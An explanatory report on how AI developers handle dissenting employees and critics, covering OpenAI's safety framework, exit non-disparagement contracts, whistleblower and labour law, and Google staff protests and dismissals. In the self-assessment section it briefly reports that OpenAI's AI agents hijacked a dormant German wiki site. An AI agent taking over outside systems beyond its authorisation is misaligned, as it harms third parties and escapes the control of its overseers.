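# How AI developers monitor and respond to dissenting staff and critics, and who oversees them

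## What companies may monitor, what staff may say, and who can check

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They largely judge the safety of those models themselves, a practice called self-assessment. Each developer writes its own safety standards, tests its models against them and chooses what to publish about the results. Much of what the public has learned about the risks has therefore come from current and former employees, outside critics, and the few researchers whom developers have given inside access.

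Companies have responded to dissenting staff and critics in different ways. Google's staff protested against its military AI work in 2018. OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign contracts that forbade them to criticise it, and in autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation into a suspected leak. Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist whose duties include tracking activism. The companies defend much of this conduct, sometimes with good reason.

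### How a developer assesses itself

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI's is the easiest to follow step by step because it lists who decides what. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so individual clauses may have changed.

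OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Outsiders can read and criticize the framework, but OpenAI's leadership decides on revisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and finds it very unclear how much assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. The 2025 revision took political persuasion off the list of tracked risks and left it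 to other company policies.

OpenAI then runs automated tests to estimate whether the model has reached a threshold. If its reviewers want more evidence, they can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. The company tests a version that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could extract, and treats the result as a lower bound. This is sensible practice, but outsiders see none of it while it happens. An outside assessor (an organisation other than the developer that examines its models, records or practices) takes part only if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it. Outsiders can even find it hard to establish whether the testing team exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that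 the team remains.

The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group weighs the test scores with other evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The public learns the outcome at most, and rarely learns who disagreed.

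In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the 2025 text of its framework, a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and said it was rewriting the framework, as it had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model reached that level. The announcement was prompt and went against OpenAI's commercial interest. But OpenAI was assessing its own model against the threshold and revising that threshold in the same month.

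Finally, the developer publishes a system card, its report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI says that for major releases it will publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. Readers see the company's conclusion and selected evidence but not the raw results, and they cannot know which tests the company left out.

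A card also cannot cover what a model does later. OpenAI officials knew that the company's AI agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026 and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September it set up a procedure for staff to flag such cases and for senior safety leaders to decide whether to look further. Kai Chen, the company's head of alignment research, conceded that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine, in remarks published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

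### What staff know, and what they may say

Employees can see much that the public cannot. At OpenAI, any employee may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Employees may also know whether a team rushed a test or a manager overrode an objection. Outside assessors need information from employees too. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, worried that staff would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Employees' accounts can be unreliable, because each person sees only part of the company and some have grievances or are wrong. But the records that would confirm or refute those accounts usually belong to the employer.

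Two kinds of contract restrict what staff can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even using public information. OpenAI's 2024 departure contracts contained both and would have barred former employees from criticising the company indefinitely (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

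Employment law adds a third pressure. Most American workers are employed at will, so their employer may dismiss them at any time, without notice and for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing someone for a protected disclosure, which is a report that qualifies for protection based on its subject, its recipient and what the reporter reasonably believes. Dismissing or otherwise harming someone in response to a protected disclosure is called retaliation.

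Disputes about dismissals tend to become disputes about motive, which is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the discrimination, and almost nobody outside the company can tell who is right.

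Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 about the limits of whistleblower protection. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary protection centres on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories broke no law. Someone who reports that a model might escape its test environment, unlike someone who reports fraud, may have no statute to point to. The signatories reasoned that companies held a great deal of non-public information about their systems' risks and had only weak duties to share it with governments. Until effective government oversight exists, they argued, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

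Sayidali and colleagues find the gap still largely open two years later. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal act that protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees, while protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53 covers AI safety, but only for risks above a catastrophic threshold. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for a bill, but lawyers who represent whistleblowers gave TechTarget much the same account of the law in 2024.

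The letter's signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body exists, staff should use it first. They claimed the freedom to go public until such a channel exists.

### The company's side

A frontier developer has a lot to lose from a leak. Some of its most valuable knowledge concerns the internal design of its models, and an engineer could give away a design idea in one conversation. American law also protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks risks losing that protection.

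Companies may also face spying. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI personnel found an encrypted recorder around 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, on 9 October. Prosecutors say that security footage shows him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI's security team also found a second device in his unattended bag, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. OpenAI said it had no evidence that he improperly accessed or extracted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),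 source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, cameras and a bag search caught conduct that a confidentiality clause would not have stopped. No court has tested them, however, and the charge is unlawful interception of speech, not espionage.

Staff face physical danger too. A user told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The user later said he was joking, and police did not arrest him.

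The last argument is that leaks reduce candour, because people who expect their drafts and objections to reach a competitor or a newspaper will write fewer of them down. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders defended the three dismissals, saying that highly critical debate happens there every day and that the work requires "a high degree of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dismissed researchers told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the dismissals had chilled open disagreement. These claims can both be true, since leaks and sudden, unexplained dismissals both make colleagues guarded.

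### Four kinds of monitoring

Arguments about "surveillance" at AI companies often run together four activities that deserve different answers.

Securing systems means controlling and recording everyone's access to them at all times. OpenAI requires multi-factor login, limits access to what a job needs, logs that access, and has on-call staff who watch for security incidents around the clock. A company could not keep its model weights safe without such measures, and few critics object to them.

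A leak investigation tries to trace a particular disclosure to a person, and it can reach far into private life. In the 2026 case, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal messages to disappear, according to the Wall Street Journal text in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An American employer has wide latitude over accounts and devices it owns, but it generally needs the owner's consent to search a personal phone. An at-will employee may fear losing their job if they refuse.

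Monitoring strangers for physical threats protects people and buildings. The proper trigger is conduct, such as a threat, a weapon or an attempt to get into an office. Anthropic has an internal "person-of-interest process" for this purpose, according to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*.

Monitoring opinion means collecting what people say or believe about a company when they have not threatened anyone or breached a duty. Companies have little security reason to do this, but it is often lawful in the United States because the First Amendment restricts governments, and a private company may read public posts like anyone else.

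The same analyst can use the same software to protect a building and to monitor dissent. An Anthropic job posting listed activism as a threat alongside terrorism and crime. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) took the posting, together with interviews given by security officials, as evidence of a system for watching dissent. Anthropic denies building any such system and describes an ordinary physical-security function, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*. The job posting cannot settle which description is right. It would help to know why the company puts a person's name on file, how long it keeps the name, and who else receives it. If the company keeps a peaceful protester's name on file after the protest is over, it is monitoring opinion, even if it calls the work physical security.

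### Who can make a company answer

Some possible checks depend on the company's consent and others on law. Outside assessors mostly depend on consent, even embedded ones, whose staff work inside the developer with standing access to its systems. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access", but told its own staff not to share model architectures. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot there.

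Regulators, legislatures and courts can issue or enforce a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. But they need a reason to ask and have to know what to ask for, and they often learn both from an employee.

| Check | What it can compel |
|---|---|
| Board committee | Reports and information from executives. At OpenAI the full board can also reverse a decision. |
| Internal reporting channel | Nothing by itself. OpenAI promises to track reports and investigate them appropriately. |
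| Outside assessor | Only the access that its contract, or a law requiring an audit, provides. |
| Regulator | Documents, testimony and often penalties, within the subjects that a statute assigns to it. |
| Legislature | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena. A letter from one member compels nothing. |
| Court | Evidence from the parties and from third parties, and remedies such as damages or reinstatement, once someone brings a case. |
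| Press | Nothing. It can publish what sources provide, and embarrassment sometimes does the rest. |

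## OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The terms also required secrecy, and the public knows them only because former employees gave the papers to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox.

### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, its equivalent of shares, which vested, or became the employee's own, in stages. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of the companies through which staff held their equity, a quarter normally vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Start-up employees tend to regard vested equity as pay they have already received, and at OpenAI it was often most of their expected pay, according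 to Vox.

Section 7.5(c) of the same agreement put that pay at risk. Departing holders who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left. A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far, and employers often ask for one, usually in exchange for severance pay. Section 7.5(c) required only the release and did not mention criticism of the company.

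The form that OpenAI then sent out contained a great deal more. In an exit letter from 2024, OpenAI (2024) reminded the leaver of the 60-day rule. In the accompanying "General Release" it offered only one thing in return for a signature: the leaver would keep the units that had already vested. The leaver, for their part, accepted these terms:

- Clause 6: they gave up every legal claim against OpenAI that a person can lawfully give up, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.
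- Clause 14: they would not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory" statements to anyone in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban also protected its officers, directors, investors and lawyers. It had no end date and no exception for statements that were true.
- Clause 10: they would keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people talked.
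- Clause 11: if OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees.
- Clause 20: disputes would go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers.

Anyone who signed had to stay silent for life and could lose their equity at any time by breaking that duty.

Clause 10 also made the arrangement hard to detect. Read literally, it prohibits disclosing the agreement's terms but not its existence. Piper, quoted by Futurism, read it more strictly, as prohibiting former employees from even acknowledging the agreement. The difference is small in practice, because a former employee who explained "I am not allowed to criticise OpenAI" would be revealing a term. A journalist or senator who heard no complaints from OpenAI's former staff could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed an agreement not to criticise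 the company.

The agreements also bound at least one person whose job was to assess the company from outside. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former employees and what they had said about their obligations, records that Beth Barnes, then head of research at the model evaluator METR, said she had recently been released from her agreement.

Departing employees also had little time to sign. Under clause 24 the offer lapsed after seven days, although the equity rules allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take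 back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

He could keep the units by signing, but he could then never criticise the company or explain his silence. If he refused, section 7.5(c) would reduce his units to zero after 60 days. He refused, and because he had not accepted clause 10, he was free to talk about what OpenAI had asked of him. His public comments helped to expose the practice.

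Vox found that most people in his position signed once the company pressed them. Anyone who refused bore the whole loss, though an honest account from inside would have benefited everyone else. Many departing employees had no wish to attack OpenAI, so the clause must have seemed easy to accept. But the contract also silenced any who later had something important to say, and the company could not know in advance who they would be.

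Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. In late May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. He had no such assurance when he made his decision.

### Did OpenAI ever take anyone's equity?

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) first reported the agreements on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision that would have allowed it.

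None of the published documents contradicts the first claim. They contain threats and legal powers, but no record of a cancellation. However, a threat of this kind works without anyone carrying it out. If nearly everyone signs, the company has nobody to punish, so it can truthfully say it never cancelled anything even though the policy succeeded.

OpenAI could also make equity close to worthless without cancelling it. Because the company was privately held, staff could sell their units only in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company arranges. After one former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new ones. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. When Vox asked about excluding people who refused to sign, a spokesperson did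 not answer the question directly, replying that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work".

Altman's second claim is harder to accept, because Piper's follow-up on 22 May showed his signature on incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that contained the 60-day rule. The documents also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", wipe out the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit release, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter that went with it. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

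Altman may have signed without reading the clause, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted his signature. At least one former employee, Todor Markov, thinks Altman knew. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov and eleven other former employees had asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov declared that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew, though this is a single account given in litigation against the company. Even if Altman's account is true, OpenAI threatened departing employees in this way for about five years without its chief executive noticing.

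On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Employees with such agreements were probably senior enough to negotiate them, and may well have known the most.

The release was also weak because OpenAI announced it in a memo, whereas clause 19 of its own form required a document signed by both sides to amend the agreement. OpenAI would have a poor case if it later tried to enforce a clause after telling hundreds of people in writing that it would not. Still, a former employee with a million dollars in unsold units might not want to rely on that, particularly as OpenAI had not promised that its critics could join future tender offers.

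### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo was one of thirteen people who signed the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI staff. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

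1. No agreement would forbid criticism about risks, and no company would punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Companies would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
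4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first demand two weeks earlier. The Decoder reported that it also had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee that included Altman. A company hotline meets at most part of the second demand, since the signatories wanted to be able to raise concerns with people the company does not employ.

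The fourth demand is the contentious one, because it would let employees disclose secrets on their own judgement. An engineer who wanted to publish would decide whether the official channel was adequate, whether it had failed, and how much confidential detail the warning needed. She might be wrong about all of these, and nobody can take back a disclosure. If the detail that makes a warning convincing also helps a competitor copy a model or an attacker defeat its safeguards, the public may end up worse off.

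The signatories replied by promising to try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. On this view, a company that dislikes unauthorised disclosures can address them by building a channel that people trust.

That reply is good but incomplete, because the signatories did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate. The objection stands if the employee decides, and employees get little protection if the company does. An independent body could decide, but none existed with that role. The objection does not apply to the first demand, because a ban on disparagement covers opinions and public facts. Clause 12 of the release and the confidentiality agreement that staff signed when they joined already protected OpenAI's secrets separately.

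Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made nearly the opposite complaint, that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. This was fair as a description, but one would expect few details from people who were complaining about confidentiality agreements and had decided not to break them.

William Saunders, another signatory, called for measures beyond disclosure by individuals. He told a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would make responsible decisions about advanced AI on its own, and he asked for an independent oversight organisation and legally binding transparency requirements (Saunders, 2024).

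### The complaint to the SEC

In July the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets. The SEC relies heavily on tips from insiders, and its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

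Kohn announced in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his law firm had filed a formal complaint on behalf of one or more current or former OpenAI employees. On 1 July he followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, which The Washington Post obtained and reported on. According to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a summary by Kohn's firm, KKC, the letter identified at least four violations. The release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others.

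| Alleged violation | What the published release provides |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clause did not exempt reports to the SEC | Clause 14 exempts rights that nobody can waive, without naming the SEC. Clause 5 separately allows leavers to give information to any federal agency. |
| Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | Clause 12 requires written consent from the chief operating officer for any disclosure and has no exception for agencies. Clause 5 points the other way. |
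| The agreements were themselves confidential | Clause 10 imposes secrecy, with exceptions for legal duties and protected rights. |
| Staff gave up the financial rewards that the law offers whistleblowers | Clause 5 waives any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues claims on the leaver's behalf. Clause 20 waives further recovery "from OpenAI". |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarised the allegation in its broadest form, that the agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about violations. The published release does not support this, since clauses 5 and 20 both permit contact with agencies. But OpenAI could impede reports without banning them. A departing employee with seven days to decide had to find the permission in clause 5 and weigh it against a broad duty of confidentiality in clause 12, and risked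 losing a large sum if they misread the contract.

The waiver of rewards looks like the more serious problem. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and Kohn cited several companies that the SEC had sanctioned for making employees sign away such rewards. OpenAI could answer that the SEC pays the rewards from its own fund, so a waiver of recovery "from OpenAI" doesn't affect them. That defence fits clause 20 better than clause 5, which isn't limited to recovery from OpenAI. The release alone can't resolve the whole complaint, because Kohn's clients also objected to OpenAI's employment agreements.

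OpenAI's reforms in May would not necessarily have protected it from SEC sanctions. Kohn pointed to the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, when the agency sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its agreements and contact the employees who had signed them. He wanted the SEC to approve an investigation of OpenAI's old contracts and to check the new ones.

No SEC order or settlement over OpenAI's agreements appears to have become public since then. That is little evidence about the merits, because the SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and may close one without announcing it. But a penalty can deter other AI companies only if they hear about it.

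Even a successful case would have had a limited effect, because Rule 21F-17 only protects reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. An employee could use it to report that OpenAI had misled its investors about safety testing, but it would not help someone who wanted to warn the public that a model was dangerous when no securities law was at issue.

### Congress asks for the contracts

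In a letter of 22 July published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators also asked OpenAI what it was doing to meet its public safety commitments and raised the reports about its employment practices. The whistleblowers had also given their SEC letter to Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers.

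Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. He then wrote to Altman himself. Grassley (2024) set a deadline of 15 August for three questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could he have copies of the new versions?
- How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed each disclosure?
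- How many SEC investigations had the company faced since 2023, and how had each one ended?

The second question was the most useful because, if staff had been asking permission to talk to the government, OpenAI's records would show whether the consent requirement worked in practice as the whistleblowers alleged. But OpenAI had no legal duty to answer, because Senator Grassley, then the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee, wrote without a subpoena. The following year he sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and his office cited the letter as part of the background to the bill.

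### Where the agreements stand in 2026

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It had the worst record on exit agreements, and it became more open largely because those agreements had been exposed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Other developers may have published theirs since, particularly after California's law on internal reporting took effect in January 2026.

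Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though milder ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that it had begun removing them in June, and that anyone who had signed one was free to mention it. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the old clauses against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising such concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. This addresses the secrecy of OpenAI's agreements, which was their worst feature. But Anthropic can change its own policy, so the same promise in a signed contract would protect former employees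 better.

A published policy also shows little about how a company treats the people who use it. OpenAI has not published how many former employees signed the old release, how many mutual agreements remain in force, or whether it ever kept someone out of a tender offer for refusing to sign. The 2024 reforms dealt with what people may say after they leave. They did not protect current staff who share information without permission, such as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

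## Staff protest at Google and the protection of labour law

US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. This protection is separate from whistleblower law, which protects employees depending on what they reported and to whom. A petition about pay is protected under labour law even if it reveals no wrongdoing, but a petition against a weapons contract may not be, however serious the objection.

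### What section 7 covers

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively and to engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Employees can act together in this last way without a union, as Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* notes. An employer that dismisses, threatens or spies on people for using their Section 7 rights breaks the law.

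Activity is concerted when employees act together, or when one of them speaks for others or tries to rally them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the act. Its case collection, *Protected Concerted Activity*, includes several dozen welders who signed a petition about poor living conditions and irregular hours, and a nurse whose employer fired her to stop her discussing favouritism with co-workers. The law does not protect a purely individual complaint. Campbell (2026), in *NLRB Affirms Decision Clearing Apple Of Unfair Firing Claim*, reports that the board cleared Apple in May 2026 because a worker had raised only "personal gripes".

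The act excludes supervisors, whom it defines by their authority rather than their job title. A supervisor is anyone who can use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, promote or responsibly direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. At an AI company, the act may therefore cover a senior scientist with no staff but not the leader of a small team. It also excludes independent contractors and managers who set company policy.

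Protest over a product or a customer is less clearly protected, because "mutual aid or protection" must concern people's interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a minimum-wage increase, although the employer had no control over the veto. The court added that the link to employees' interests can become too weak for protection to apply. In 1953 it had upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute.

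Staff who demand only that a product not be sold to the army therefore have a weak claim to legal protection. Their claim is stronger if they also demand the right to refuse military assignments, since that concerns their own work. They are more likely to be protected when they defend a colleague's job. Bock, a lawyer at the labour board, describes a case in which the board protected an employee who had pressed for someone else to be rehired.

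Employees bring a section 7 claim by filing a charge with the board, and can't take it to court themselves. The board's general counsel, whom the president appoints, decides whether to prosecute by issuing a complaint, which is an accusation rather than a finding. An administrative law judge hears the case, and either side can appeal to the board's members and then to a federal court. The board can order reinstatement with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can last for years, a former board attorney told Fortune (2021).

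### Project Maven, 2018

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of its targeting work. Google said at the time that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Staff who objected did not want to help build weapons. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that thousands signed a petition and several resigned.

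Google gave in to the protest because it needed the staff and they were willing to leave. It let the contract lapse, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The dispute appears never to have reached the labour board, so nobody ruled on whether section 7 covered the protest.

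One engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google then "started to crack down on internal communication", closing its internal social network and many mailing lists. She may have learned some of this from former colleagues, but such a crackdown would help explain why later protests were harder to organise.

### The dismissals of 2019

On 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four software engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. It told staff that the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of data security policies by opening documents outside the scope of their jobs. The engineers said that Google had fired them for organising opposition to its work with US Customs and Border Protection, according to Fortune (2019).

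Google dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, soon afterwards. Google had hired IRI, a consulting firm known for helping employers avoid unions. Spiers had written a few lines of code so that colleagues who visited IRI's website saw a browser message about their right to take part in protected concerted activities. Google said she had abused privileged access to change a security tool.

A year later the labour board's general counsel accused Google of illegally spying on organisers and firing two of them, as Abril (2020), in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*, reported. Vice's *Here's the NLRB Complaint Alleging Google Illegally Fired and Surveilled Workers* sets out the allegations:

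- From September 2019 Google repeatedly viewed a slide presentation that employees had made in support of a union drive at HCL, a Google contractor in Pittsburgh.
- In November its managers twice interrogated staff about opening internal documents, and on the second occasion also about colleagues' calendars.
- The same month it banned staff from opening colleagues' calendars without a business purpose, in order to discourage organising.
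- It enforced its rules on access to documents only against people who had engaged in protected activity.
- It dismissed Berland and Spiers, and suspended Rivers, to discourage others.

Google replied that it supported its employees' labour rights but that these employees had seriously breached its policies and its trust. Its position had some merit. Both sides agreed that the employees had opened calendars, which the employees said they did to organise protests against the use of IRI, and a company must be able to discipline an engineer who misuses a security tool. But a company can also use a valid security rule as a pretext, which is why the allegation of selective enforcement mattered. If Google ignored the same conduct by people who were not organising, data security was probably not its real reason.

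The case also showed that the same facts can lead to different decisions depending on who is general counsel. Peter Robb, appointed by Donald Trump, took up the dismissals of Berland and Spiers but rejected the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. In May 2021 Peter Sung Ohr, the acting general counsel under Joe Biden, found that Google had "arguably violated" the law in dismissing those three as well, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by CineMontage.

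No judge ruled on the merits. Berland settled separately in 2021. The judge ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as privileged, according to Masmoudi (2022). The hearings then stopped during a dispute over whether Kent Walker, the company's legal chief, had to testify. In March 2022 the other four settled on undisclosed terms, the board did not object, and the judge dismissed the case. The workers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said her clients were exhausted and had given up the chance to reveal more about Project Vivian, which she described as Google's effort to quell activism, according to Dave and Love.

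Someone on the workers' side told Vice that the documents showed Google "watching individual organizers very closely". Because the case was settled, that claim was never tested. Spiers concluded that a company willing to fight in court could fire anyone it wanted.

Labour law can work better than that. In 2024 Walker told all staff to "refrain from commenting" on the government's antitrust case against Google, inside or outside the company, and the Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge. The union's *Union Victory Against Google's Antitrust Gag Order* (2025) reports that the company settled the charge with an agreement that protects staff who speak about the case. The charge took about eight months, compared with more than two years for the dismissals, and nobody had to win back a job.

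### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. These risks included the models' energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also wrote to an internal mailing list that the company's diversity efforts were futile and that colleagues should stop working on them.

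Google said it was accepting Gebru's resignation and ended her employment at once. It told her that parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it for internal review only a day before the external deadline. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her for criticising the company. Well over a thousand Google employees signed a letter in her support.

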